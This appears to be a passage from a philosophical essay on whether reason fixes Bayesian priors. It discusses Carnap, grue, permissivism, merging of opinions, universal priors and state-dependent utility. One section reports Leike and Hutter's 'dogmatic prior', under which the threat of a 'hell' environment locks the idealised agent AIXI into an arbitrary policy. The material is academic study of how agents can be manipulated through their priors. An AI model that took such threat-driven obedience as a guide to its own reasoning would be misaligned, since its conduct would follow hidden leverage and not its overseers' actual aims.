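| 10 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| 1,000 | 0.503 | 0.5005 |

A person with L = 0 takes the observed proportion as the probability of the next result, so she is certain of it after a single trial. As L grows, the probability stays closer to one half, whatever she observes. Two of the raven-watchers from the previous section fit this family. The one who began by treating every proportion of black ravens as equally likely has L = 2, and the one who treated ravens as tosses of a fair coin has an infinite L. The one who expected alternating colours doesn't fit, because the formula doesn't depend on the order of the observations. Carnap's rules therefore exclude her prior, but they still allow a wide range of priors between the other two.

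In 1950 Carnap favoured a single rule, which sets L equal to *k*. Two years later he compared choosing L to choosing a tool, since people may consider how well it has worked and how easy it is to use, and may change it later. He also showed that the best value of L depends on how common each kind of result is in the world, which nobody knows in advance. A small L does well where one kind is far more common than the others, and a large L does well where all kinds are about equally common.

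In work published after his death, Carnap treated the disagreement between objective and subjective views of probability as largely one of emphasis. People building a system of rules have some freedom and face some limits at each step, and subjectivists stress the freedom while objectivists stress the limits. Many readers concluded that he had moved from a logical view of probability to a subjective one, although he insisted that his basic view had never changed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* partly supports him, explaining that a measure of confirmation, for Carnap, belongs to a linguistic framework that scientists adopt and shouldn't be wholly identified with anyone's personal degrees of belief.

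Patrick Maher defends a similar position in *A Conception of Inductive Logic*. He proposes replacing the vague everyday word "probability" with a precise function specified by definition. He argues that the usual complaint, that Carnap's probabilities are arbitrary, doesn't apply to such a definition. That may be right, but it makes the result less useful to someone who wants reason to settle the prior. Someone who prefers another definition, with L = 10 instead of L = 2, may have a less convenient concept, but she hasn't made a mistake about what to expect.

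The formula's result also depends on how people sort their observations. Suppose someone divides the failures into nine kinds, so that *k* is 10, and follows Carnap's earlier rule that L equals *k*. After the same 8 successes in 10 trials, she gives the next success a probability of (8 + 1)/20 = 0.45, while a person who recognises only one kind of failure gives it 0.75. The problem is worse for universes. Nobody has observed a sample of them, so *n* is zero and the formula gives each kind a probability of 1/*k* whatever L is, just as the principle of indifference does.

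### Simplicity and grue

Perhaps reason requires people to give more weight to simple hypotheses. Scientists usually prefer a simple theory to a complicated one that fits the data equally well, and the universal prior turns that preference into exact probabilities. But the past success of simple theories can't justify the preference, for the reason Hume gave about predictions in general.

A better argument is that infinitely many programs can't all have equal weight. At most a thousand programs can have a weight of one in a thousand or more, because the weights can't add up to more than one. Similarly, only finitely many can have a weight above any other positive number, so all sufficiently long programs must have tiny weights. Anyone who assigns ordinary probabilities to an infinite list of programs therefore eventually favours shorter ones. But they could still prefer longer programs to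 shorter ones for the first billion bits, so the argument doesn't justify any preference among hypotheses that people could actually write down.

A more serious difficulty is that simplicity depends on language. Goodman's example is "grue", the model for the "blite" ravens in the previous section. An emerald is grue if it is green and somebody observes it before 2050, or if it is blue and nobody does. Both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" imply that every emerald examined so far is green, so the observations raise the probability of both by the same factor. If someone starts with probabilities of 0.2 for green and 0.02 for grue, the ratio will still be ten to one after a million emeralds. Meacham notes that no Bayesian can avoid this, whether or not she thinks reason determines the prior. Anyone who expects green emeralds after 2050 must get that expectation from her prior.

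She might say that the grue hypothesis is more complicated because it mentions a date. Goodman answered by introducing a second word, "bleen", for things that are blue and observed before 2050, or green and not observed before then. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" has to define "green" as "grue and observed before 2050, or bleen and not observed before then". In that language, our hypothesis is the one that mentions a date. The length of a computer program likewise depends on the machine that runs it.

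One reply is that green is a more natural property than grue, since a colour meter can detect it without a clock. Meacham doubts that this is enough, because even if one way of dividing up the world is more natural than the others, we still need a reason why our beliefs should follow it. We also know how colour meters work from experiments that we interpreted using the expectations now in question. Waiting for evidence won't settle the matter either. Meacham's 2013 version of grue used the year 2020, and emeralds first seen since then have refuted the hypothesis that all emeralds are grue in that sense, but the same problem arises if we change the date to 2050.

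Most people nevertheless feel sure that any rational being should expect green emeralds. If they are right, coherence isn't the only requirement on a prior. But Meacham argues that even then, the example rules out only some priors and gives no reason to think that just one remains. He adds that a subjective Bayesian can agree that people *like us* should expect green, because humans have similar minds and so probably similar priors. She then disagrees with most people only about beings whose minds are very different from ours.

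### Uniqueness and permissivism

Uniqueness is the view that a body of evidence allows exactly one rational degree of belief in any hypothesis. Permissivism is the view that it sometimes allows more than one. The updating rule and the evidence determine how a prior changes, so a Bayesian who accepts uniqueness must hold that only one prior is rational.

White argued for uniqueness in 2005 with the example of a juror. Suppose the evidence in court allows her to conclude rationally either that Smith is guilty or that he is innocent. She could study the evidence carefully, or she could pick at random between a pill that would make her believe he is guilty and one that would make her believe he is innocent. Either way she would end up with a permitted belief. White thought that she would then have no better chance of reaching the truth by studying the evidence than by taking a pill. But studying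 the evidence is obviously better, so he concluded that the evidence can't permit both beliefs.

In *Permission to Believe*, Schoenfield (2014) replies that what a person may believe depends on her epistemic standards, meaning her way of weighing evidence, which for a Bayesian is her prior. Part of having such standards is expecting them to lead to the truth. Suppose the juror thinks her way of weighing evidence gives the right verdict in eight trials out of ten. A randomly chosen pill would give the right verdict in only five, so she has good reason to refuse the pill. If the pill would work by changing her standards, she should refuse it for the same reason, since she has to judge the new standards by the ones she has now.

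White could ask why the juror expects her standards to be more accurate than others that are equally rational. Schoenfield admits that the juror has no reason independent of those standards, but points out that believers in uniqueness can't give an independent reason for their standards either. This answers the charge that permissivists face a special demand they can't meet. Still, someone who accepts uniqueness can say that rational beliefs tend to be true and that she has tried to be rational, but a permissivist has to add that she happens to have one of the more accurate sets of rational standards.

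Meacham finds other gaps in the argument. A permissivist can hold that two beliefs are both acceptable but that people should reach them in the right way, which rules out taking a pill to form one. Uniqueness doesn't guarantee true beliefs either, because the same evidence can occur in a world where Smith is guilty and in one where he is innocent, and the single rational prior will mislead the juror in one of them. Permissivism looks worse than uniqueness if one judges a theory by the least accurate belief it permits, but better if one judges it by the most accurate.

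White's example concerns opposite beliefs, but a milder permissivism would allow only different degrees of confidence. *Extreme Permissivism Revisited* rejects the view that evidence can permit both a belief and its opposite, but describes the milder view as extremely popular and considerably more plausible. The milder view still matters in the bank key example, because if reason permits any weight from 0.7 to 0.8 for the slow universes, one rational buyer can build the classical computer while another builds the quantum computer.

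Permissivists also argue that uniqueness has strange consequences. Schoenfield points out that, under uniqueness, a person's evidence determines one exact number for how confident she should be that there are more than three hundred elephants. General principles, such as preferring the best explanation, don't yield such a number, so believers in uniqueness seem to need a huge number of facts about rationality that nothing explains. Schoenfield also cites palaeontologists who have read the same journals but disagree about what killed the dinosaurs. Their evidence may differ slightly, but it is hard to believe that their other experiences account for the whole disagreement.

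*A New Argument for Uniqueness about Evidential Support* argues that permissivists have something to explain too, since they have collected examples of permissive cases without explaining why those cases are permissive or how permissive they are. If a weight of 0.7 for the slow universes is rationally permissible and 0.69 is not, that boundary needs explaining as much as a single correct number would. A permissivist can avoid this problem by accepting every coherent prior, but must then accept the prior on which ravens alternate.

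Ginger Schultheis raised another problem with boundaries in 2018. Someone whose degree of belief is near the edge of the permitted range, but who isn't sure where the range ends, can see that a degree of belief nearer the middle is rational whenever theirs is, and may be rational even if theirs isn't. They therefore seem to have a reason to move towards the middle and no reason to stay. In *Uniqueness and Modesty*, Bradley (2021) thinks that permissivists can block this argument, and that the issue is whether people should be certain that their degrees of belief are rational. If they should, someone near the edge has nothing to gain by moving.

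Rational people may also differ for reasons unrelated to their priors. Lota and Hlobil argue in *Resolutions Against Uniqueness* that two people who share all their evidence, prior beliefs and standards can still differ in the attitudes they explicitly adopt, because different questions interest them. One may have a definite opinion about slow universes while the other has never considered them. This modest form of permissivism would hold even if reason determined a single prior.

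### A prior that is an accident of upbringing

Schoenfield is mainly interested in people who discover where their standards came from. Suppose a woman grows up in a religious community, thinks hard about the arguments for God's existence and finds them convincing. She then learns that if she had grown up elsewhere, she would have rejected the same arguments and become an atheist. Should she become less confident that God exists?

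If uniqueness is true, she probably should. At most one of the two communities taught its children the right standards for this evidence, and she needs some reason, independent of the disputed arguments, to think it was hers. She is like a student who solves a logic problem and then learns that someone may have put a drug in his coffee that makes people reason badly. He can't dismiss the worry by rechecking his proof, because he would be relying on the same reasoning he has cause to doubt.

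How a permissivist should respond to such discoveries depends on what is worrying about them. One worry is that the belief might be *irrational*. The woman can set this aside if the case is permissive and both communities would have given her rational standards. Another worry is that the belief might be *false*. If she ignores all her reasoning about God, she has no ground for thinking that her community led her to the truth. But Schoenfield argues that this second worry applies equally to someone with no community. She imagines a perfectly rational man who considers the same arguments alone in a cave. If he ignores his reasoning, he has no ground for expecting to be right either, since he knows that the evidence permits both answers. Anyone who thinks that the woman must give up her belief for this reason has to say the same about the man, and so must reject permissivism.

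Schoenfield concludes that people needn't become much less confident when they learn that a permitted belief is an accident of upbringing. Together with her reply to White, this amounts to advising people not to take the pill, but not to worry if they find they have already taken it. She explains the apparent conflict by a change in standards. Before taking the pill, a person judges it by her current standards and expects it to make her less accurate. Afterwards, she judges by her new standards, which support her belief.

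The conclusion applies only if a case is permissive, and Schoenfield assumes this about religion without arguing for it. She is also less confident about influences that come later in life. The philosopher G. A. Cohen noticed that he accepted a distinction between truths of meaning and truths of fact because he had studied at Oxford, and that he would have rejected it if he had gone to Harvard. By the time people reach university, they already have standards, and a belief they pick up there may conflict with those standards without their noticing. Beliefs from childhood are less likely to conflict in this way, because people form so many of their other beliefs around those early beliefs.

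Most people who have a weighting over universes acquired it as adults, from a book or a mailing list, so even on Schoenfield's view they have some reason to check whether it fits the standards they had before.

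## Whether evidence makes the starting weights unimportant

Many Bayesians think that where a prior came from matters little, because evidence will soon make the prior irrelevant. The two agents who watched a small quantum computer work illustrate the idea. One started with even odds on the slow universes and the other with odds of 1:99, and after one successful test only the first would have built a quantum computer to crack the bank's key. A second, independent success would multiply each agent's odds by 18 again. The sceptical agent's odds would rise to 324:99, a probability of about 0.77. This is above the threshold of three quarters, so both agents would now build the computer.

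If this always happened in time, people with different priors could simply wait until they agreed.

### Merging of opinions

In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a general theorem about when evidence does bring opinions together. Suppose Ann and Ben have different priors, see the same endless series of observations, and update by Bayes' rule. If Ann gives probability zero to everything that Ben gives probability zero, then Ann is certain that their opinions will merge, meaning that the largest difference between their probabilities for any future event will shrink towards zero. If the condition also holds in the other direction, Ben is certain of this too, as QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* explains. In *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"*, Miller and Sanchirico (1996) summarize the two-way condition as the requirement that Ann and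 Ben "agree on what events are possible".

Suppose the observations are tosses of a coin that may be biased. Statisticians often describe a person's opinion about the bias with a distribution called Beta(*a*, *b*), which works as if she had already seen *a* heads and *b* tails. After *h* heads in *n* real tosses, her probability that the next toss lands heads is (*a* + *h*)/(*a* + *b* + *n*). Ann starts with Beta(1, 1) and Ben with Beta(1, 99), and every toss lands heads.

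| Tosses so far, all heads | Ann's probability of heads next | Ben's probability of heads next |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.990 | 0.505 |
| 10,000 | 0.9999 | 0.990 |

After a hundred heads in a row, Ben still thinks tails is about as likely as heads. He needs 10,000 heads in a row to reach the opinion Ann held after 100. Somebody who started with Beta(1, 1,000,000) would still give heads a probability of only 0.01 after those 10,000 tosses, and her prior also satisfies the condition of the theorem. After any given number of tosses, somebody whose prior satisfies the condition could still disagree with Ann.

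Carol, who is certain that the coin is fair, will never agree with Ann. Carol gives probability zero to the possibility that more than nine tosses in ten land heads in the long run, while Ann starts by giving it one chance in ten. Yet Carol doesn't rule out any finite run of tosses. She gives even 10,000 heads in a row a probability of 2^(−10,000). The condition concerns infinite series of tosses, so nobody can check it by asking two people about a finite number of them.

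The condition can also hold in only one direction. Dave thinks the coin is fair with probability one half, and spreads the other half evenly over all possible biases. Dave allows everything that Carol allows, so Carol is certain that he will come to agree with her, but Dave gives this a probability of only one half. He expects that if the coin is biased, they will end up disagreeing completely, with Carol certain that heads will make up half of all tosses in the long run and Dave certain that they won't.

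### Objections from Earman and Belot

Parmigiani (2012), in *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory*, sums up the theorem as showing that all rational and "not too opinionated" agents will agree given enough common data. The philosopher John Earman had objected in 1992 that the result depends heavily on this qualification. People whose priors allow exactly the same things already agree about a great deal, and the theorem gives them no reason to. It also puts no limit on how long they will take to agree. And agreement is certain only according to the agents' own priors. There can be a series of data on which Ann and Ben never agree, but both of them give all such series together a probability of zero.

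Gordon Belot developed this last point in 2013. Suppose someone watching an endless series of coin tosses wonders whether heads will eventually stop for good. She gives this a probability of one half, with some weight on every way it could happen, and otherwise thinks the coin is fair. A long run of tails makes her confident that heads have stopped, and a long ordinary mixture makes her confident that they never will. Now imagine a series that alternates between the two, each time continuing until she changes her mind. Her opinion never settles, and any finite beginning could continue in this way. Such series are typical in a standard topological sense, yet she must be certain that she will not meet one. Belot thought it irrational to be so confident of one's own success.

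Adam Elga replied in 2016 that the certainty depends on countable additivity, the axiom that de Finetti rejected, so a Bayesian who gives up the axiom can be more modest. Jessi Cisewski and colleagues instead criticized the standard for which series count as typical. By that standard, the proportion of heads in a typical series of tosses swings forever between nearly zero and nearly one. Hardly anybody expects a coin to do that, so a prior doesn't seem flawed for giving such series no weight.

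The second reply seems to answer the charge of arrogance. It doesn't restore the defence of arbitrary priors, because someone who has to choose a machine this year needs agreement this year.

The theorem means something slightly different if, as Dai holds, the weights express how much a person cares about each universe. Two people who see the same evidence then both disregard the universes they can no longer affect, so their choices converge, just as their opinions would if the weights expressed beliefs. But "with probability one" now means "in all the universes that matter to the person in question". Each can admit that their choices never converge in some universes, and that those universes count for nothing in her decisions.

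### The constant between two machines

Universal priors meet the condition of the theorem whichever machines they come from. If a translator of *c* bits lets machine U run programs written for machine V, the shortest program for a string on U is at most *c* bits longer than the shortest one on V. This is the invariance theorem. Every program for V also has a counterpart on U with 2^(−*c*) times its weight, so for every string *x*, however long,

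M_U(*x*) ≥ 2^(−*c*) × M_V(*x*).

The prior from U therefore cannot rule out anything that the prior from V allows, and a translator in the other direction shows the converse. So each prior implies that their predictions will almost certainly merge. (Assigning a universal prior's leftover weight to histories that stop turns the prior into an ordinary probability distribution.) But Sterkenburg (2026) notes in *Solomonoff Induction* that for any two universal priors, there are sequences on which their predictions never merge.

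Evidence can overcome even the factor of 2^100 that a 100-bit translator allows. Suppose one agent gives the slow universes even odds and another gives them odds of 1 to 2^100. Each successful test of the small quantum computer multiplies the odds by 18, so the second agent needs 25 successful tests before it is willing to build a large one. A factor of this size is decisive for someone with no relevant evidence, but it matters little once someone has thousands of independent measurements.

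Whether the evidence is relevant depends on where the machines differ. In 1999 a member of the Everything List objected that one could build a universal machine on which a universe of magical flying rabbits has a very short program. Schmidhuber accepted this, but pointed out that one can create only a few such exceptions, and that almost all other universes would need programs of almost the same length as before.

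However, a few exceptions may be enough. In *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, Hibbard (2008) showed how to give any chosen environment half of the total weight. His machine computes that environment if the program starts with a 1. If the program starts with between one and *n* zeros followed by a 1, the machine runs forever without output. If it starts with *n* + 1 zeros, the machine runs the rest as an ordinary universal machine would. All other environments keep their weights relative to one another, as Schmidhuber said, but with *n* = 100 they share a total weight of less than 2^(−100).

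If the favoured universe contains rabbits that fly today, a look out of the window rules it out, and the agent returns to the ordinary weights. But if the rabbits only start to fly in 2050, the favoured universe fits everything anyone sees before then, so until that year the agent keeps expecting them to fly. As with the grue hypothesis, evidence that rival universes predict equally well does not lower this universe's weight relative to theirs.

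Sterkenburg makes the same point about the order of the choices. If we fix two machines and then let a sequence grow, the difference between its complexities on the two machines, divided by its length, goes to zero. But if we fix the sequence first, we can then choose two machines that make the difference as large as we like. People who dispute the right prior for *our* universe are in the second case, because they have seen one finite history and are still choosing the machine.

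### Solomonoff's bound

Solomonoff proved a limit on the total error of someone who predicts with a universal prior. Let a computable process μ, which may involve chance, produce a series of 0s and 1s, and let K(μ) be the length in bits of the shortest program for computing its probabilities. At each step, take the difference between the true probability of a 1 and the predicted one, and square it. Then

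expected sum of the squared errors over all steps ≤ (ln 2 / 2) × K(μ).

The proof starts from the fact that a universal prior is a mixture in which μ has a weight of about 2^(−K(μ)), so it gives every string at least that fraction of the probability that μ gives it. Suppose forecasters lose one bit when they gave a probability of 1/2 to what happened, two bits when they gave it 1/4, and so on. Then, on any series, someone using the universal prior loses at most about K(μ) bits more than someone who knew μ from the start. The expected extra loss at each step, measured in natural logarithms, is at least twice the squared error. Converting from bits to natural logarithms introduces the factor ln 2, about 0.69.

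If K(μ) is 100 bits, the squared errors add up to at most 34.7 on average. Each error of 0.5 or more adds at least 0.25 to the sum, so a series contains fewer than 139 such errors on average, even if it never ends. This is a strong guarantee for someone who makes millions of predictions and cares about the total.

The bound doesn't determine when the errors occur, so the next prediction may be bad even after a million good ones. A forecaster could even lose all 100 bits at once by giving a probability of 2^(−100) to what happens next, as someone might in 2050 if she expects the rabbits to fly. She also can't work out how much error remains, because K(μ) depends on the process she is trying to discover. K(μ) depends on the machine too, and a 100-bit translator can raise the limit by another 34.7. The bound also requires the process to be computable, which is an assumption about the world that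 no prior can guarantee.

Sterkenburg (2016) argues in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor* that the prior's real assumption is effectiveness, roughly that a computable process produces the data. He rejects reading the bound as evidence that reason favours simple hypotheses. Any mixture that gives each computable process some weight *w* has a similar bound, with −log *w* in place of K(μ). This is true even of a mixture that gives more weight to longer programs over the first billion bits. Someone who uses that mixture can lose far more before she learns from a simple process, but she can lose less if the process is complicated.

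### When the agent also acts

A predictor sees what happens next even when its prediction is wrong, but an agent sees only the results of its own actions, so a bad prior can keep it from collecting the evidence that would correct the prior. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Leike and Hutter studied this problem in AIXI, an idealised agent that Hutter had defined earlier. AIXI weighs all computable environments by a universal prior and chooses the actions that maximise its expected reward. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and later ones count for less.

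Leike and Hutter's "dogmatic" prior can make AIXI follow almost any computable policy. Suppose AIXI gets a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, and the policy gets only every third bit right. One possible environment matches the predictions of an ordinary universal prior as long as AIXI follows this policy, but never gives another reward once AIXI departs from it, an outcome Leike and Hutter call hell. The dogmatic prior gives this environment a weight of 1/2 and multiplies all the ordinary weights by 0.005. It is still a universal prior, because every computable environment keeps some weight.

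When the weights are scaled to add up to one, the threatening environment has a probability of 1/1.01, or about 0.99. Departing from the policy is therefore worth less than 0.01, even if it would earn the highest possible reward in every other environment. Following the policy is worth about a third, so AIXI follows it. While it does, the threatening environment and the ordinary prior predict the same observations, so the threatening environment's probability stays at about 0.99 forever. AIXI would have done better by tossing a coin, which gets half the bits right.

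The translator from this prior's machine back to the ordinary one needs only about seven extra bits. These raise Solomonoff's bound on a predictor's total squared error by about 2.4, which is a small increase. But the same seven bits can determine everything an agent ever does, because its caution can keep it from taking the actions that would reveal its error.

Leike and Hutter found limits to this effect. AIXI abandons the policy if it expects the policy to earn almost nothing, since it then has little to lose. The threat also fails if AIXI cares only about the next reward. In one class of environments, where every situation remains reachable and the agent looks ever further ahead, the best Bayesian policy learns to act well. The problem arises from mistakes that an agent believes it could never undo, and many important decisions risk such mistakes.

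These results also undermine the claims that AIXI is optimal. One such claim uses a measure of intelligence that Hutter proposed with Shane Legg, which is an agent's expected reward across all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior. AIXI gets the highest score if the measure and the agent use the same machine. If they use different machines, AIXI can score close to the minimum, and a policy of doing nothing can score close to the maximum.

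No policy dominates AIXI in Wald's sense, but here the same is true of every policy, because for any policy and any rival, some computable environment rewards the policy and punishes the rival at the first point where they differ. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence that depends on the choice of machine.

One remedy is to look for a natural machine that rules out such priors. Leike and Hutter suggest requiring short translators to and from some reference machine, but admit that this only moves the choice to the reference machine. The other remedy is to make the agent explore more than its prior recommends. One such agent eventually does well on average in any computable environment, whatever machine it uses. But it has to try things that it considers very likely to be disastrous, and it can meet the standard by falling into a trap where no choice makes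 any difference. It seems doubtful that an agent should ignore its prior about which actions are dangerous to show that the prior doesn't matter.

Someone who shares Dai's view would say that the dogmatic agent cares mostly about universes in which disobedience leads to hell, and that it acts well by that standard. If its weights express how much it cares about each universe, it hasn't failed to learn anything.

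### Universal or usable

Critics often object that the universal prior depends on the choice of machine and that no algorithm can compute it. Its defenders reply that different universal priors merge, and that computable methods can approximate them. The philosopher Sven Neth has argued that these replies conflict, because the computable approximations do not always merge with each other. A defender can insist on priors that converge but that nobody can use, or accept usable approximations and again face the dependence on arbitrary choices.

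An argument that Hilary Putnam published against Carnap in 1963 helps to explain why. For any computable method of prediction, we can build a computable sequence by always choosing as the next bit one that the method considers no more likely than the other. The method never learns to predict this sequence well. A second computable method that gives the sequence some weight from the start will come to predict it almost perfectly, so the two methods can see the same evidence forever without agreeing.

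Sterkenburg reaches a similar conclusion about approximation. Running more and more programs approximates the weights of a universal prior from below, but the prior's predictions are ratios of those weights, and approximations to the ratios can move up as well as down. Anyone who uses these approximations has to decide when to stop calculating. If a computable rule makes that decision, the resulting method is computable and Putnam's argument applies to it. If no computable rule does, we can't really carry out the method. Sterkenburg concludes that there is no universal method of prediction, which supports the subjectivist view that every prior builds in assumptions that suit some circumstances and not others.

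A weaker option is a computable method, such as Filan and colleagues' variant of the speed prior. Two people who use methods of this kind will agree in the long run if an algorithm can estimate the world's probabilities in polynomial time. But before seeing the evidence, they need some reason to expect such a world.

### Universes that no evidence separates

Even an ideal agent with unlimited time cannot learn which of two universes it is in if both give it the same observations. Bayes' rule never changes the odds between them, whereas it can change the odds between green and grue emeralds, though only after the date when the two hypotheses start to predict different observations. The Blackwell and Dubins theorem doesn't help, because it concerns opinions about future observations, and two people can fully agree about those while disagreeing about what produces them.

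Two programs of equal length could print the same history, one quickly and one slowly. The universal prior weights them equally, while the speed prior favours the fast one. The inhabitants see the same events at the same moments of their history either way, so no experiment within that history could tell them which program is running. The same difficulty arises with a simulation that never shows any sign of being one.

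An agent that cares only about its own experiences can ignore such differences, since they never affect what it will see, but most people care about more than that. Suppose a woman can leave money to a hospital on a distant planet that she will never hear from. In one universe, the planet has patients, and the gift does five times as much good as the money would do at home. In another universe, which looks the same to her, the planet is empty and the gift does no good. She should send the money only if the first universe has more than a fifth of the weight. Her evidence can't change that weight, so it will be the same when she signs the will as it was at the start.

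## Whether belief and preference can be told apart in an agent's choices

Suppose the woman leaves her money to the distant hospital. We can't tell from her will whether she thinks it quite likely that the planet has patients, or doubts it but cares so much about any patients there that the small chance is worth taking.

Dai's view treats the weights on universes as part of an agent's values rather than its beliefs, which matters only if the two differ. An agent's choices are the obvious place to look for a difference. Easwaran (2014) points out in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems* that justifications of expected utility generally start from an agent's preferences and calculate the probabilities and utilities they imply. If two different sets of probabilities and utilities fit the same preferences, we can't tell from this calculation which set is the agent's own.

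### The same purchases from different beliefs

Ida and Nora both want to crack the bank's key. Ida thinks slow and fast universes are equally probable, and a million dollars is worth 1 to her in either. Nora gives slow universes a probability of 0.1, but a million dollars is worth 5 to her in a slow universe and 5/9 in a fast one.

| | Slow universes | Fast universes |
|---|---|---|
| Ida: probability × worth of a million | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 |
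| Nora: probability × worth of a million | 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 | 0.9 × 5/9 = 0.5 |

An act's score depends only on these products, so Ida and Nora always make the same choice. Both value the quantum computer at 0 and the classical one at 1.

Evidence doesn't make their choices differ either. If seeing a small quantum computer work multiplies the odds on slow universes by 18, Ida's odds rise from 1:1 to 18:1 and Nora's from 1:9 to 2:1. But money still matters nine times as much to Nora in a slow universe as in a fast one, so slow universes outweigh fast ones by 18 to 1 in both women's decisions.

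Nora's utility is state-dependent, meaning that how much a prize is worth to her depends on which state of the world is actual. This is common. In 1971 the economist Robert Aumann gave Savage the example of a man whose wife faces a dangerous operation. Suppose the man thinks she has an even chance of surviving. He would still rather bet $100 on her survival than on a coin toss, because the money would mean little to him if she died. Someone using Savage's method would wrongly conclude that he thinks she will probably live.

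The man satisfies Savage's axiom about the ranking of prizes, since he prefers $100 to nothing whether or not his wife survives. But a unique probability requires the money to be worth the same to him in both cases, and it isn't.

Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane showed in 1990 that the probabilities we infer from a person's choices can depend on which prize we assume has constant worth. In a simplified version of their example, a dollar buys 100 yen in one state and 300 yen in another, and a woman is equally happy to receive a dollar in either. If we assume that a dollar has constant worth, her probabilities are 1/2 and 1/2, and a yen is worth three times as much to her in the first state as in the second. If we instead assume that a yen has constant worth, the same choices give probabilities of 3/4 and 1/4.

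To find somebody's probabilities for slow and fast universes, we would therefore need a prize that is worth the same to her in both. We can't assume that an hour of happiness is such a prize, because Dai and Finney were arguing about whether it should count as much in a slow universe as in a fast one.

### Questions about imaginary lotteries

One way to separate belief from preference is to ask people what they would choose if the probabilities were different. Schmeidler, Karni and Vind (1983), in *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities*, require an agent's actual preferences to be consistent with her preferences under a hypothetical probability distribution over the states.

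Suppose we ask Ida and Nora which machine they would buy if slow and fast universes were equally probable. Ida would still buy the classical computer. Nora's products would become 2.5 for slow universes and about 0.28 for fast ones. The slow universes would then have nine tenths of the total, which is above the threshold of three quarters, so she would buy the quantum computer. Nora weighs slow against fast universes at 9:1 in her hypothetical choices and at 1:1 in her actual ones, so her actual odds on the slow universes must be 1:9.

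*On the determination of subjective probability by choices* (2000) objects that this system relies on an arbitrary auxiliary probability and so does not guarantee a unique answer, but finds that another system, by Karni and Schmeidler, does guarantee one. *An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences* (2016) generalises that second system. It adds a second set of preferences, over lotteries that determine both the state and the prize. One such lottery might give equal chances of a slow universe with a million dollars and a fast universe with nothing. The two sets of preferences must agree within each state.

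Nobody can offer such a lottery, so we have to rely on what people say they would prefer. That seems acceptable for the man in Aumann's example, who can tell us how he would bet if his wife's operation were safer. It helps less with universes. Somebody who thinks only one universe is real can imagine a lottery that selects it. If all universes are real, as Dai proposed, there is nothing for the lottery to select, and an agent whose weights express how much she cares about each universe may not know what we are asking her to suppose. The method separates belief from value for people who already accept that they have beliefs about which universe is real.

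### Jeffrey's theory

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey developed a decision theory in which the probabilities can change even if we don't allow the worth of a prize to vary freely from state to state. Ethan Bolker supplied its axioms. Jeffrey assigned a probability P and a utility V to every proposition, including those about what the agent does. *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism* (Broome, 1990) uses the example of a swim with friends, which may or may not include a cramp. The utility of the swim is the average of its utilities with and without the cramp, weighted by their probabilities given that the swim takes place.

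This approach suits universes because a complete history of a universe includes what the agent does and what happens to her. Samet and Schmeidler (2019) call such states "comprehensive". They show that if someone's ranking of sets of these states satisfies certain axioms, a probability and a utility can represent it.

Bolker proved that P and V represent the same preferences as P′ and V′ if and only if

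P′(X) = P(X) × (*c*V(X) + *d*) and V′(X) = (*a*V(X) + *b*) / (*c*V(X) + *d*),

where the numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* satisfy three conditions. First, *ad* − *bc* must be positive, which keeps the ranking from reversing. Second, *c*V(X) + *d* must be positive for every possible X, so that no probability becomes zero or negative. Third, *c*V + *d* must equal 1 for the proposition that is certain to be true, so that the new probabilities add up to one.

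Suppose a buyer in the bank key example hasn't decided which machine to buy, and gives each combination of machine and universe a probability of 1/4. The table uses *a* = 1, *b* = 0, *c* = 0.2 and *d* = 0.9.

| | P | V | P′ | V′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum computer, slow universe | 0.25 | 2 | 0.325 | 1.54 |
| Quantum computer, fast universe | 0.25 | −2 | 0.125 | −4 |
| Classical computer, slow universe | 0.25 | 1 | 0.275 | 0.91 |
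| Classical computer, fast universe | 0.25 | 1 | 0.275 | 0.91 |
| Quantum computer | 0.50 | 0 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Classical computer | 0.50 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.91 |
| Slow universe | 0.50 | 1.5 | 0.60 | 1.25 |

The probability of a slow universe rises from 0.5 to 0.6, but the buyer's ranking of propositions stays the same. If everything is worth between −2 and 2 to the buyer, other values of *c* and *d* can give the slow universe any probability between 1/6 and 0.7.

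Oddly, under P′ the probability of a slow universe is 0.72 if she buys the quantum computer and 0.5 if she buys the classical one, as if her purchase were evidence about the laws of physics. We could require that her purchase not be evidence about them, which in this example would force *c* = 0 and restore the original probabilities. But we would be adding that requirement on her beliefs ourselves, since it doesn't follow from her preferences.

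Savage's theory imposes the same requirement from the start, since its states must have probabilities that don't depend on what the agent does. It also assumes preferences over many more options than Jeffrey's does. As Broome explains, Savage's agent must rank gambles that attach any outcome to any state, even causally impossible ones, such as a gamble in which a coin toss determines tomorrow's weather. In the bank key example, the agent would have to rank an act whose outcome in a fast universe is a working large quantum computer.

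The probabilities in Jeffrey's theory are unique if utility has neither an upper nor a lower limit, because any *c* other than zero would then make some probability negative. But it is hard to tell whether someone's utility is unlimited. Broome thinks it is unclear which feature of a person's preferences would show this, and he finds Jeffrey's own condition for it intuitively opaque.

Another way to get unique probabilities is to add preferences about conditionals. Richard Bradley's *A Unified Bayesian Decision Theory* (2006) includes prospects such as "if it rains tomorrow, the trip to the seaside will be cancelled". On his account, the value of "if the universe is slow, I buy the quantum computer" is the probability of a slow universe multiplied by how much the purchase adds to the value of a slow universe. In the original columns of the table, a slow universe is worth 1.5 overall and 2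 with the quantum purchase, a difference of 0.5. If the conditional is worth 0.25 more to the buyer than a proposition that is certain to be true, her probability of a slow universe is 0.25/0.5 = 0.5. This method doesn't need a prize of constant worth. But Bradley doubts that we can interpret these preferences as choices, because what people choose reflects their attitudes to conditionals only indirectly.

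In 2009, Nesov made a more radical proposal, which was to represent preferences by two probability measures instead of a probability and a utility. To get the second measure, Q, from the original columns of the table, we add 3 to every utility so that all of them are positive, multiply each by its probability, and scale the products to add up to one. The agent prefers whatever has the higher ratio of Q to P. Here the ratio is about 1.14 for the classical computer and 0.86 for the quantum one.

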